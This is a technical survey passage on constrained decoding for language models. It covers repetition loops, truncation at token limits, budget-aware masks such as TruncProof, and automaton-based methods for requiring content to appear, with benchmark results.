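Many endless outputs are loops, in which the model keeps repeating the same passage. Each repetition tends to make the next one more probable. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) examines when a decoder can still leave a loop. The tokens in a loop are known in advance, so the probability that the loop continues for another $m$ repetitions is the product of the token probabilities over those repetitions.

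With plain sampling, the probability of each loop token is below one, so some chance of leaving the loop remains at every step. Top-$p$ sampling can remove that chance. If the threshold is 0.9 and the loop token has a probability of 0.9 or more, the filter keeps only that token. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. They gave eleven open models sentences and structured snippets repeated up to 200 times. With top-$p$ at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, while none were locked with plain sampling.

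If the decoder applies the mask before the top-$p$ filter, it can lock a position to a single token much earlier. Suppose that after a digit the model gives the comma a probability of 0.30 and the closing bracket 0.02, and the mask allows only these two tokens. Renormalizing raises their probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06, so top-$p$ sampling at 0.9 keeps only the comma. Applying the mask first prevents dead ends but can make an array impossible to close.

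A common countermeasure is to lower the scores of tokens that would continue a repetition. If the penalty has an upper limit, it cannot break a sufficiently strong loop. Chen and Wang found this weakness in DRY, a penalty popular among people who run models on their own computers. It grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage, but to protect formatting it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. JSON contains such characters every few tokens, so the penalty stays small.

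Loops are also most common in structured text. When prompted for structured output under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its outputs and Llama-3.1-8B in 16%, compared with 0% and 7% for prose. Chen and Wang extended DRY with a second penalty that grows with the number of times a continuation has already occurred. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, loops fell from 167 to 34, and the number of outputs that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to zero.

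Such a penalty forces the decoder out of a loop, but the text may still never end. For example, an array that lists the digits of π can go on forever without looping.

### Loops under a grammar mask

JSON allows any number of spaces and line breaks between elements, so a mask for the full grammar permits an endless run of them. Li, Rahili and Zhao cite user reports of whitespace loops in Outlines, an open-source decoding engine, and of similar problems in Ollama, a program for running models locally, and in OpenAI's JSON mode. Outlines' developers responded by allowing only a single space. The restriction excludes no data, since whitespace outside quoted strings has no meaning in JSON, but other repetitions remain possible.

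Li, Rahili and Zhao met the same problem in their system, which writes scripts for a video game. Its mask enforces types and variable names as well as syntax. They prove that every finished script runs without errors and terminates, partly because they limit each "while" loop to 100 iterations. But they don't guarantee that the decoder will finish writing a script. They generated ten sets of scripts for each of eight prompts and counted any output of more than 1,500 tokens as a failure. The constrained system failed only in this way, typically by repeating itself endlessly. Without the mask, the same model typically failed through syntax errors and undefined variables. Li, Rahili and Zhao suggest that the model gets a constraint slightly wrong and, when the mask blocks its intended continuation, repeats itself or writes junk.

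*Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) reports a similar pattern for diffusion models. Its decoder checks that every partial text can still become valid, but a few outputs were invalid. All of these had reached the maximum length, and the paper attributes them to the model's tendency to repeat content such as spaces or line breaks.

The usual sampling filters can help keep an output from ending by removing the end token. Iturbide and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters for a number in scientific notation, using the recommended temperature and top-$p$ threshold. The end token was rarely among the candidates left after filtering.

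Runaway outputs are now rare in ordinary text generated without a mask. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) examined 45,000 responses from three models and found only 31 that reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. In 25 of these, the last 4,096 tokens were one passage repeated exactly, and in four of those the passage was a single token.

Developers can also calculate bounds on the chance that a particular prompt produces a valid, finished output. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that explores the tree of possible outputs, always examining the most probable unresolved output next. The total probability of the valid finished outputs found so far is the lower bound. Adding the probability of everything still unresolved gives the upper bound.

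The same calculation works with masked probabilities, but it can't detect endless outputs. For the arrays that close with probability $1/(k+1)^2$, the lower bound after 1,000 digits is 49.95% and the upper bound is 100%, because the open array could still close. Exploring further brings the lower bound closer to 50% but leaves the upper bound at 100%. For GPT-2's decimals, the probabilities of valid endings and dead ends add up to one, so the probability of an endless output is zero.

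## Token limits, forced endings and masks that count remaining tokens

In practice, serving systems stop generation at a token limit, so every output ends, but it may not be valid. For example, if the decoder for digit arrays has a limit of six tokens and the sampler writes "[1,2,3", the system returns the array without its closing bracket.

### What truncation returns

Iturbide and colleagues treat a token limit $n$ as a change to the model's probabilities. While the text $u$ has fewer than $n$ tokens, the probabilities stay as they are. Once it has $n$ tokens, the end token gets probability one:

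$$p_n(v \mid u) = \begin{cases} p(v \mid u) & \text{if } |u| < n, \\ 1 & \text{if } |u| \geq n \text{ and } v \text{ is the end token}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

According to a corollary in their paper, the texts that such a system can return, over all limits $n$, are exactly the prefixes that the model can reach without a limit. Every returned text is a reachable prefix, because the limit changes nothing until the last step. Conversely, if the model can reach a prefix of $n$ tokens, a system with limit $n$ can return it.

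With an exact mask and plain sampling, the decoder can reach exactly those prefixes that can be completed to a text in $L$, so the returned texts make up $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$. At a limit of six tokens, the digit-array decoder returns either a complete array of at most five tokens or an unfinished one of exactly six. Truncation therefore guarantees that decoding ends, but no longer that it ends only with a text in $L$.

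Whether a parser can detect truncation depends on the language $L$. An unfinished JSON record is never valid, so the parser will reject it. But if the output is a bare number and the token limit cuts 1250 after the 5, the result is 125, which is valid but wrong. Similarly, if a list has one entry per line, a cut between two lines leaves a shorter list that looks complete.

A token limit can also keep an output from getting stuck at a dead end. For example, GPT-2 got stuck when generating decimals, after texts such as "0.7". A limit of three tokens (the zero, the point and one digit) would have ended all of those outputs as valid numbers.

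### How providers signal truncation

Language model providers let a calling program attach a JSON schema to a request, and they use constrained decoding to make the response follow it. They guarantee partial correctness, meaning that the response matches the schema if generation finishes. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, a response may fail to match the schema if it reaches the token limit. The Chat Completions interface gives such a response the finish reason "length", while the Responses interface gives it the status "incomplete" and the reason "max_output_tokens". OpenAI leaves the calling application to detect and handle these cases.

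Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that when generation stops at the token limit, the stop reason is "max_tokens" and the output may be incomplete and not match the schema. It advises callers to retry with a higher limit, which suggests that Anthropic's mask does not count the remaining tokens. Google Cloud's corresponding value is "MAX_TOKENS".

A truncated response still counts as a successful request. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the stop reason is a field in a successful response, while errors have their own status codes. A program that checks only for failed requests will therefore pass an incomplete record to its parser. If the text is streamed, the stop reason arrives in a separate event, and a reader may already have acted on the text by then.

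For ordinary prose, Anthropic also suggests that the caller send the partial answer back and ask the model to continue from there. This does not suit a record under a schema well, because a new request would presumably start its mask at the opening brace again, and Anthropic does not let callers supply the beginning of a JSON output. If the limit cuts off a tool call, Anthropic tells callers to repeat the whole request with a higher limit.

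The signal that output was cut off can be missing. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user deliberately set very low limits. GPT-5 mini's responses included the reason for the cutoff, but GPT-5's left that field empty every time. A careful caller therefore checks the signal and also parses the text.

If the schema bounded every part of the record, the caller could prevent truncation, because $L$ would have a longest member and the token limit could be set above its length. Current schemas only partly allow this. OpenAI supports a maximum number of items in an array but doesn't list maximum length among its supported string properties, so a developer has to express that limit as a regular expression. Anthropic supports neither cap directly. Most of its software libraries move the unsupported cap into the field's description,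 where it can influence the model's output but doesn't enforce a limit. Some of these libraries then check the finished answer against the original schema.

Even a caller that correctly handles an output stuck in a loop may wait a minute for it to reach the token limit and then pay for all the useless tokens. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders as saying that with these features "failures are rarer but more catastrophic". OpenAI's current guide still warns that JSON mode, the older feature that enforces JSON syntax without a schema, can produce endless whitespace if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. As a precaution, the service rejects any JSON-mode request that doesn't contain the word "JSON".

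### Three ways to force an ending

A serving system can stop generation and report that it did so, or it can make the model finish its output. The guarantee in the second case depends on which ending the system forces.

| Forced ending | What it secures | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| End token at the limit | The output ends | The text may be outside $L$ |
| Only closing tokens near the limit | The output ends in $L$, if closing starts early enough | Content that no longer fits |
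| End of the reasoning phase at a budget | The answer gets a share of the limit | The rest of the reasoning |

Inserting the end token at the limit produces the same text as truncation. It may be worse for the caller, who is not told that the model had not finished if the system reports this end token like any other. Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, asked Gemma2-2B, a small open model, for 100 JSON records and set each limit about 10% above the length of the correct answer. With XGrammar's mask and truncation at the limit, only 5 of the 100 outputs were valid JSON.

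Permitting only closing tokens is a better idea, but the decoder sometimes needs other tokens before it can close a structure. After "[1,", a closing bracket would break the array, so the decoder first needs another digit. In a JSON object, a comma commits the model to another field with a name, a colon and a value. The decoder also has to know when to start closing, and no fixed reserve of tokens suits both deep and shallow nesting. If it starts when five tokens remain, seven nested arrays with one token per bracket would end with two brackets open, while a flat array would stop growing four tokens earlier than necessary.

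#### Reasoning budgets

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before their answer, and these steps count toward the same limit. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens, visible tokens and invisible formatting tokens against one maximum, and warns that a response may reach it before any visible text appears, in which case the caller pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. OpenAI says reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and recommends that developers who are starting to experiment reserve at least 25,000 for the reasoning and answer together.

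Users have reported responses that reached the token limit before the model began its answer, both with and without schemas. One report on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 mini returns incomplete response when using web_search_preview due to max_output_tokens limit*, describes a request with a strict schema and a limit of 8,000 tokens. The model made 15 to 20 web searches and reached the limit without writing any JSON. On Google's forum, *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS* shows a Gemini 2.5 Pro response with 65,535 reasoning tokens and no answer. The mask for the answer has no effect in these cases because generation ends before the decoder applies it.

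The reply to the Gemini user recommended a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens, which would have left more than 64,000 tokens for the answer. A hard budget needs a mechanism that ends the reasoning phase, such as inserting the marker that separates reasoning from answer. Reasoning doesn't have to follow a formal syntax, so it can stop after any token.

If the model's reasoning is cut off before it reaches a conclusion, its answer will follow the schema but may be a guess. How much accuracy this loses must depend on what the remaining reasoning would have done. Most of the few responses that reached 65,536 tokens in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* were repeating a single passage, and stopping those earlier would probably have lost little. Stopping a model halfway through a long calculation could lose more.

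A budget also doesn't guarantee that the answer will fit. In another report on Google's forum, *Gemini Batch API invalid JSON when finish_reason is MAX_TOKENS*, the model had used 2,168 tokens for reasoning and 6,010 for a record that was still open when generation stopped. Removing the reasoning would have made room for about a third more text, which might not have been enough.

Reasoning-effort settings are weaker than token limits. OpenAI describes its setting as guiding how much the model thinks, so it affects how long the reasoning is likely to be but doesn't set a maximum.

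### A deadline that a mask can enforce

Replacing "ends in $L$ eventually" with "ends in $L$ within $N$ tokens", not counting the end token, puts a deadline on a liveness property, as the ninety-second rule did for the pedestrian light. In the padded encoding, the result is a safety property because it combines the safety property "ends only when in $L$" with a length limit, which is also a safety property. A mask can therefore enforce it step by step, provided that the mask is computed using the number of tokens needed to reach the nearest valid ending.

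Let $d(u)$ be the smallest number of tokens that turns the prefix $u$ into a member of $L$, with $d(u) = \infty$ if none do. A budget-aware mask permits the token $t$ after $u$ if and only if

$$|u| + 1 + d(ut) \leq N,$$

and permits the end token if and only if $u \in L$. The three terms on the left are the tokens already written, the token under consideration and the shortest completion after it.

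This is the exact mask for the smaller language of strings in $L$ with at most $N$ tokens. If that language is nonempty, the earlier proof applies, so the decoder never gets stuck, can end only with a string in $L$, and can produce any string in $L$ that fits within the limit. The decoder must also end, because the number of remaining tokens falls by one at every step.

Take digit arrays that must contain at least one digit, so that "]" can no longer directly follow "[". The shortest distances to completion are:

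| State | Distance | A shortest completion |
|---|---|---|
| start | 3 | "[1]" |
| after "[" | 2 | "1]" |
| after a digit | 1 | "]" |
| after a comma | 2 | "1]" |
| closed | 0 | none needed |

With $N = 6$, a run that tries to write a long array goes as follows:

| Text so far | Tokens left | Tokens each choice would need | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 6 | "[": 3 | "[" |
| "[" | 5 | digit: 2 | any digit |
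| "[1" | 4 | comma: 3; "]": 1 | comma, "]" |
| "[1," | 3 | digit: 2 | any digit |
| "[1,2" | 2 | comma: 3; "]": 1 | "]" |
| "[1,2]" | 1 | none | the end token |

After "[1,2", only two tokens remain. The ordinary mask permits either a comma or the closing bracket, but continuing with a comma would take three tokens (the comma, a digit and the bracket), so the mask that counts remaining tokens permits only the bracket. The two masks are identical before this step, so the limit has no effect on the run until then.

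For a regular language, computing the distances is a shortest-path problem on the token automaton. An engine can solve it once, before generation, by searching backwards from the accepting states. The distances depend on the vocabulary. If it contained the token "2]", the distance after a comma would be 1 instead of 2, and a comma would be possible after "[1,2".

#### What the deadline does to the content

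The mask redirects outputs that would have run past the limit. Suppose the sampler closes the array with probability 1/2 after each digit. At a limit of six tokens, the three methods give these results:

| Method | One digit | Two digits | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask, cut at the limit | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Budget-aware mask | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Ordinary mask, retry if truncated | 67% | 33% | 0% |

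The budget-aware mask turns all the outputs that would have been truncated into arrays with two digits. Retrying preserves the model's relative probabilities among the arrays that fit, and takes 1.33 attempts on average. When nearly every attempt overruns the limit, retrying becomes impractical, while the budget-aware mask still needs only one attempt.

The mask guarantees only that the output is valid. If the model is looping through [1,1,1,… with a limit of 101 tokens, the result is an array of fifty ones. If it is printing spaces after an opening brace, the mask closes the brace with the last token and returns an empty object that used the whole limit.

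Worse, nothing in the output shows that content was lost. If a model is listing a patient's five allergies and the mask forces the array to close after two, the output still parses and ends with a normal end token, whereas a truncated list would have failed to parse. A serving system could detect such cases by recording whether the limit ever blocked a token that the ordinary mask would have permitted.

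### How TruncProof counts

For JSON with unlimited nesting, the distance also grows with the number of open brackets. TruncProof, which Kato and Tarashima presented in May 2026, uses the parser's stack to find the distance.

It uses an LL(1) parser, which works from the top of the grammar downwards and chooses each rule by looking at just the next symbol. LL(1) parsers can't handle every context-free grammar, but they can handle JSON. Their advantage here is that the stack holds the symbols still to come. (A bottom-up parser, the more common kind in decoding engines, builds its structure from the symbols it has already read.)

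Nested arrays show how this works, with their grammar in a form that suits the parser. An *array* is "[", then *contents*, then "]". *Contents* are either nothing or an *item* and a *rest*. A *rest* is either nothing or a comma, an *item* and another *rest*. An *item* is a digit or an *array*. After "[[1", the stack reads

$$\textit{rest}, \ \texttt{]}, \ \textit{rest}, \ \texttt{]}.$$

Each *rest* can be empty and each bracket takes one token, so the distance is 2. A comma would put an *item* on top of the stack. The shortest *item* is a single digit, so the distance would rise to 3. The parser can compute the distance by adding up the minimum token counts of the symbols on the stack, without searching for a completion.

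TruncProof prepares the prices in advance:

- For each terminal symbol (a string, a number, a bracket and so on), a table gives the smallest number of tokens that completes the symbol from each state of its automaton. Inside a string, one quotation mark will do. If the symbol can no longer be completed, the price is infinite.
- A second table does the same for pairs of consecutive symbols, because one token can finish a string and also supply the comma after it.
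- A third gives the cheapest way to write out each nonterminal symbol, such as *item* or *rest*, as the sum of the prices of the terminals it turns into.

Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, computes all three. The preparation took about five seconds in the tests.

At each step, the lexer splits the text into finished symbols and a remainder, and the parser lists every sequence of one or two symbols that could come next. For each sequence and each token $t$ in the vocabulary, TruncProof looks up the automaton's state after the remainder and $t$. With $n$ tokens already written, the mask rule amounts to

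$$n + 1 + C + D \leq N,$$

where $C$ is the price of finishing the one or two symbols from that state and $D$ is the total price of whatever then remains on the stack. The final mask contains every token that passes for at least one sequence. An infinite $C$ excludes tokens that break the grammar, so one inequality covers both syntax and length.

JSON has about 15 terminal symbols, so there are at most 225 pairs to check. The time to search directly for the shortest completion would grow exponentially with the number of symbols still needed, which increases with nesting depth.

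TruncProof approximates the number of tokens needed to complete the output. It counts the tokens for each symbol further down the stack separately, although a single token such as "]]" may cover two symbols. Each symbol's count corresponds to real tokens, so the total can be too high but not too low. The mask may therefore start closing the output slightly earlier than necessary and block a few outputs that would just have fitted.

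### A test with tight limits

Kato and Tarashima tested TruncProof on JSON-Mode-Eval, a set of 100 tasks. In each task, the model receives a schema and a prose description of, for example, a wireless access point's settings, and must produce the matching record. Earlier work had allowed 400 tokens per answer, about six times the average length of the reference answers. Kato and Tarashima allowed 1.1 times the length of each reference, which leaves six or seven spare tokens for an average answer of about 67 tokens.

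The table gives the results for Gemma2-2B. "Exact match" means that the output contains the same data as the reference. Beam search kept ten candidate texts at a time.

| Method | Valid JSON | Follows schema | Exact match | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, greedy | 1% | 1% | 0% | 22 ms |
| SynCode, greedy | 4% | 3% | 0% | 24 ms |
| XGrammar, greedy | 5% | 5% | 3% | 22 ms |
| Outlines, greedy | 36% | 33% | 22% | 459 ms |
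| TruncProof, greedy | 100% | 62% | 21% | 26 ms |
| TruncProof, beam search | 100% | 85% | 37% | 61 ms |
| TruncProof, tree search | 100% | 86% | 58% | 518 ms |

Across all decoding strategies, the other methods produced valid JSON in 1% to 36% of cases. They failed mainly because the model used up its tokens on spaces and line breaks that make JSON easier to read. Asking for compact output in the prompt raised XGrammar's rate only from 5% to 8%, and Outlines' rate fell from 36% to 17%.

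The perfect syntax score is expected from the proof, so the exact matches are more informative. With greedy decoding, TruncProof got 21% of the records right and Outlines got 22%, although nearly two thirds of Outlines' outputs were malformed. On Llama2-7B, the other model in the test, the figures were 2% and 4%. So under greedy decoding, the budget-aware mask prevented malformed records but didn't produce more correct ones than the best of the older engines.

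Greedy decoding keeps the model's heavy indentation until the mask starts blocking tokens that the content requires. The rest of the record then has to fit into the remaining tokens. Many of these records also broke the schema, because TruncProof enforced only the general JSON grammar, which allows an object to close before all its required fields are present. A budget-aware mask for the schema itself would prevent that. For a fixed schema without recursion, the shortest-path method for regular languages would be enough.

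Before choosing each token, tree search runs 20 trials. In each trial, the decoder follows a promising continuation, finishes the text greedily under the mask, and scores the result by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the unmasked model assigns to its tokens. It then picks the token that led to the highest-scoring text. A text that uses too many of its tokens on whitespace has to end unnaturally and scores badly, so the decoder can detect the problem while it can still avoid it. On Llama2-7B, tree search raised exact matches from 2% to 41%.

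Beam search did not help the other engines. Valid outputs fell from 36% to 4% for Outlines and from 5% to 1% for XGrammar. Beam search looks for probable texts, and a truncated record can be very probable because its probability doesn't include the tokens needed to finish it. Kato and Tarashima checked this for SynCode and found that its truncated outputs were more probable per token than the reference answers. Under TruncProof, the outputs that reached the limit were less probable than the references, so beam search favored other outputs.

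The mask alone added 3.9 milliseconds per token on Gemma2-2B, or 18%, and 1.4 milliseconds on Llama2-7B. Tree search was 11 times slower than greedy decoding with the same mask on Llama2-7B, and 20 times slower on Gemma2-2B, where it took 518 milliseconds per token. At that rate, a record of 67 tokens takes 35 seconds instead of less than two.

A developer who can raise the limit will usually prefer to do that. The test uses tight, fixed limits and sets each one from the length of the correct answer, which nobody knows in a real application. Both models are also small and old by late-2026 standards. The 100% rate of valid syntax should carry over to other models because it comes from the mask, but the exact-match rates could be quite different.

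### Limits too small for any valid output

The guarantee requires that some member of $L$ fits within the limit, that is, $d(\varepsilon) \leq N$, where $\varepsilon$ is the empty string. If the limit for nonempty digit arrays is two tokens, the decoder starts at a dead end because the budget-aware mask blocks every token. The engine can detect this before decoding by comparing $d(\varepsilon)$ with $N$, and it should then reject the request. An ordinary mask would let the model generate up to the limit and return an invalid text, since no valid text fits.

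Providers already reject some token limits. For requests that trigger compaction, OpenAI rejects any maximum below 20,000 tokens. That minimum is fixed, whereas $d(\varepsilon)$ depends on the schema and can range from one token to hundreds if the required field names are long.

A limit just above $d(\varepsilon)$ is hardly more useful. For a record with a city, a number of days and a temperature unit, the shortest valid output has an empty string for the city and a single digit for the days. This output satisfies the schema but doesn't describe the trip. The engine can compute the length of the shortest valid record, but it can't compute how many tokens the correct record needs.

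Reasoning can make a sufficient limit insufficient while the model is still working. To prevent this, the mask can treat the reasoning, the marker that ends it and the answer as a single output. During the reasoning phase, the distance to completion is then $1 + d(\varepsilon)$, one token for the marker and the rest for the shortest answer. After $r$ reasoning tokens, the mask permits another only if

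$$r + 1 + 1 + d(\varepsilon) \leq N.$$

This guarantees a valid answer but may leave only enough tokens for an empty one, so a developer would replace $d(\varepsilon)$ with the length of a realistic answer. The reasoning budget then adjusts to the token limit.

Developers can also design the schema so that a forced ending does less harm. OpenAI requires every field to be present but lets a field take the value null. If the temperature unit may be null, a model that runs short of tokens can output null instead of choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. However, the mask doesn't favour null over an equally short invented value, so the choice still depends on the model's probabilities.

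## Requirements that something must appear

A JSON schema can require a price because the price has its own field, and the mask prevents the model from closing the record until that field is present. Free text has no fixed place for a price. If an answer must mention a price somewhere, give a source or respond to every question it raises, the requirement is a liveness property.

Blocking the end token until the item has appeared gives partial correctness, but it does little to make the item appear. Suppose a model has finished an answer without naming a source. It gives probability 0.95 to the end token, 0.001 to the token that begins a citation and 0.049 to everything else. Blocking the end token multiplies the other probabilities by 20, so a citation follows with probability 2% and other text with probability 98%. If the same probabilities recur after every further sentence, 67% of the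 outputs still have no source after 20 more sentences.

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, measured how often this kind of postponement runs into the token limit. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for JSON function calls of at most 128 tokens. With an ordinary mask, about 95% of the outputs satisfied the constraint. With a mask that also counts the remaining tokens, all of them did. Generation with this mask took 1.10 times as long as unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for the ordinary mask.

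Counting tokens guarantees that the required item appears, but it may appear in a useless place. In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) required a text of at most 64 tokens to include at least one of six keywords, including "uses", on both sides of the word "and". With only a mask, the model wrote a normal sentence about an actress who "uses an iron to curl her hair", then the word "end" dozens of times, and finally "and uses" just before the limit. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sentence that must end with "in the park". A tool that only masks produced a text ending in "an heavily secured.in the park".

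### From a formula to an automaton

Linear temporal logic over finite sequences can express such requirements exactly. Its operators include $G$ ("at every position"), $X$ ("at the next position") and $U$ ("until"). *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli et al., 2026) defines $\varphi \, U \, \psi$ as true if $\psi$ is true now or at some later position, and $\varphi$ is true at every position before that. "Eventually $\psi$", written $F\psi$, is the special case in which $\varphi$ is always true.

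"The text names a source" is written as $F\,\textit{source}$, and "no conclusion before a source" is written as $\neg\textit{conclusion} \; U \; \textit{source}$, which also requires the source to appear. Ansarifard and colleagues count a sequence without an end marker as incomplete and therefore as a violation, so a truncated answer fails even if it names a source.

Every formula of this logic translates into a deterministic finite automaton. Take "every $p$ is later followed by $q$", or

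$$G(p \rightarrow F q),$$

and let $p$ be the token "Question:" and $q$ the token "Answer:", which gives the two-state automaton mentioned earlier. Each state stands for what the rest of the text still has to satisfy. At the start, that is the formula itself. Once the model writes "Question:", the rest must satisfy the formula and also $Fq$. A second "Question:" adds another $Fq$, which changes nothing, and an "Answer:" removes it. No other demand ever arises, and the moves between the two states are:

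| State | After "Question:" | After "Answer:" | After any other token | May the text end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing pending | answer pending | nothing pending | nothing pending | yes |
| answer pending | answer pending | nothing pending | answer pending | no |

The mask permits every ordinary token in both states, and only the end token depends on the state. With a limit of 100 tokens, if an answer is still pending after 99, a mask that also counts tokens permits only "Answer:" as the last token. The output then ends with a heading and no answer under it.

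The formula is also weaker than "answer every question raised", because three questions followed by a single "Answer:" satisfy it. A stricter version is

$$G(p \rightarrow X(\neg p \; U \; q)),$$

which forbids a new question while one is pending. The mask then blocks "Question:" in the second state. If the text may leave several questions open and must answer them one for one, the automaton needs a counter, and no finite number of states will do. For a fixed list of $n$ numbered questions it has to remember which are still open, which takes $2^n$ states, or 1,024 for ten questions.

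### Beam search ranked by progress

Collura, Tit and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, use the automaton to decide which candidate texts are worth continuing. (They later reissued the method under the name ABS.) Their example requires the words "cat" and "politician", in either order, before the end token:

$$(\neg\textit{end} \; U \; \textit{cat}) \wedge (\neg\textit{end} \; U \; \textit{politician}) \wedge F\,\textit{end}.$$

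"Cat" takes one token in their example, "politician" three and the end token one. The distance from each state to acceptance follows from these costs:

| Written so far | Tokens still needed |
|---|---|
| neither word | 5 |
| "cat" | 4 |
| "politician" | 2 |
| both words | 1 |
| both words and the end token | 0 |
| the end token too early | infinitely many |

The search keeps $k$ candidate texts and repeats four steps:

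1. The model computes the log-probability of every possible next token for each candidate.
2. The algorithm blocks each token that leads to a state whose distance exceeds the number of tokens left.
3. It raises the score of tokens that complete a missing word or begin one.
4. It keeps the $k$ extended texts with the highest total scores.

At the end, it ranks the surviving texts by the model's own probabilities, without the bonus, and returns the best.

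The bonus in the third step grows as the deadline approaches. With distance $d$ and $r$ tokens left, its strength is

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\min} + (1-\alpha_{\min}) \cdot \min\left(1, (d/r)^{\gamma}\right).$$

Apart from a small correction term, the new score is $\alpha$ times the best score at that step plus $1-\alpha$ times the token's old score. Suppose the best token has log-probability −1 and "cat" has −9, a probability of about 1 in 8,000. With $\alpha_{\min} = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and both words missing, the score of "cat" rises to −4.4 with 31 tokens left, to −3 with ten left, and to −1 with five left, which equals the best token's score.

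Collura and colleagues prove that the returned text satisfies the formula if the distance at the start is no greater than the maximum length $T$. By induction, every surviving candidate has a distance no greater than the number of tokens left, so the distance is zero when no tokens are left. The proof also needs each candidate to have at least one permitted extension, which may not hold when a word spans several tokens. In the published pseudocode, the state changes only when a word is complete. For example, a candidate that contains "cat" and has a distance of four, with four tokens left, could still write "politician" and end. But after the first token of "politician", the recorded distance is still four and only three tokens are left, so the pseudocode blocks that token. An automaton that reads tokens, like those of Koo and colleagues, would avoid the problem because each token of the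 word would bring it one step closer to acceptance.

In the tests, every output met its requirement. The main test was CommonGen, a benchmark in which the model must write an everyday sentence using three to five given concepts, in any grammatical form. The model was GPT2-large, with 64 candidates. TRIDENT scored 47.9 on BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with reference sentences, against 32.1 for Ctrl-G, the system by Zhang, Kung and colleagues. On SPICE, which compares the objects and relations that the sentences describe, TRIDENT scored slightly lower, at 29.3 against 30.8. At a maximum length of 32 tokens, it took a little over half as long as Ctrl-G.

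A harder version of the benchmark also required the concepts to appear in a fixed order. Llama 8B with TRIDENT again included all of them every time. With only a prompt, GPT-4 reached 83% and GPT-4o 74%, but o1, an early reasoning model, reached 99.8%, and its text scored similarly for quality. For a short list of words, a good model may not need a mask if missing the remaining 0.2% is acceptable.

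### Estimating whether the item will still come

TRIDENT's bonus depends on distance and deadline, but doesn't consider whether the current wording makes the missing word likely to appear later. The correction that Alpay and Senturk describe accounts for this by weighting each token by $F$, the probability that the model would go on to complete the text validly. $F$ is hard to compute because it requires a sum over all continuations. For a text that must end with "so the answer is", the number of continuations grows exponentially with the length.

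Ctrl-G gets around this with a second, much simpler model. A hidden Markov model is always in one of $h$ hidden states. At each step it moves to a new state with fixed probabilities and then writes a token with probabilities that depend only on that state. Its future therefore depends on its current state alone and not on the whole text, which makes the sum manageable. Ctrl-G works in three stages:

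1. It samples texts from the language model and trains the hidden Markov model to imitate them. For TULU2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, this took 5 million samples and 32,768 hidden states.
2. The user supplies the requirement as a deterministic automaton.
3. During generation, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the hidden Markov model's estimate that the finished text will satisfy the requirement.

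The first stage does not depend on the requirement, so a new requirement needs no new training. For the third, let $R_k(z,s)$ be the probability that $k$ more tokens bring the automaton from state $s$ to an accepting state, if the hidden state is $z$. With no tokens left, $R_0(z,s)$ is 1 if $s$ is accepting and 0 otherwise. For larger $k$,

$$R_k(z,s) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z) \sum_{v} P(v \mid z')\, R_{k-1}(z', \delta(s,v)),$$

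where $\delta(s,v)$ is the automaton's state after token $v$. Ctrl-G fills this table once, backwards from the maximum length $n$. It treats every text as exactly $n$ tokens long, with padding after the end. A token from which the requirement is out of reach within $n$ gets weight zero, so the method contains a mask that counts tokens.

A hidden Markov model with a single state shows how the weights increasingly favor the required item as fewer tokens remain. Suppose the model emits the item with probability 0.02 at every step, ignoring the end token. While the item is missing, $R_k = 1 - 0.98^k$. If 50 more tokens can follow the current one, a token other than the item has weight 0.64, and the item itself has weight 1. If only five more can follow, the other tokens have weight 0.10, and at the last position they have weight zero. With thousands of hidden states, the weights also differ among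 those other tokens. If the sentence must end with "in the park", a word such as "walking" may lead to states that often produce "park", which raises its weight long before the phrase has to appear. Ctrl-G's sentence for this task was "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

On CommonGen, all of Ctrl-G's outputs included every required concept. FUDGE, an earlier method that steers the same kind of model with a trained classifier but does not guarantee that the output meets the constraint, included them all in 47% of its outputs.

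Dang and colleagues combine this lookahead with sequential Monte Carlo sampling. The decoder develops several partial texts at once, weights each to correct for how it chose the tokens, and regularly replaces low-weight texts with copies of better ones. With 16 texts, lookahead raised the share of correct function calls from 69.7% to 71.5%. It lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2% on a test of database queries with a single text. Generation took 3 to 10 times as long as without a constraint, depending on the number of hidden states. The benefit in these two tasks is modest, perhaps because a function call leaves less room than a story for an item to land in the wrong place.

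### Requirements with very large automata

Some short requirements, such as "the 20th token from the end is a keyword", need very large deterministic automata. Because the text could end after any token, the automaton's state must record which of the last 20 tokens were keywords, and this takes about a million states. A nondeterministic automaton needs only about 20 states, because it can start a new branch at each keyword and count off the remaining tokens there. Nondeterminism doesn't reduce the number of states for every requirement. For example, "all $n$ keywords appear" takes $2^n$ states in either kind of automaton.

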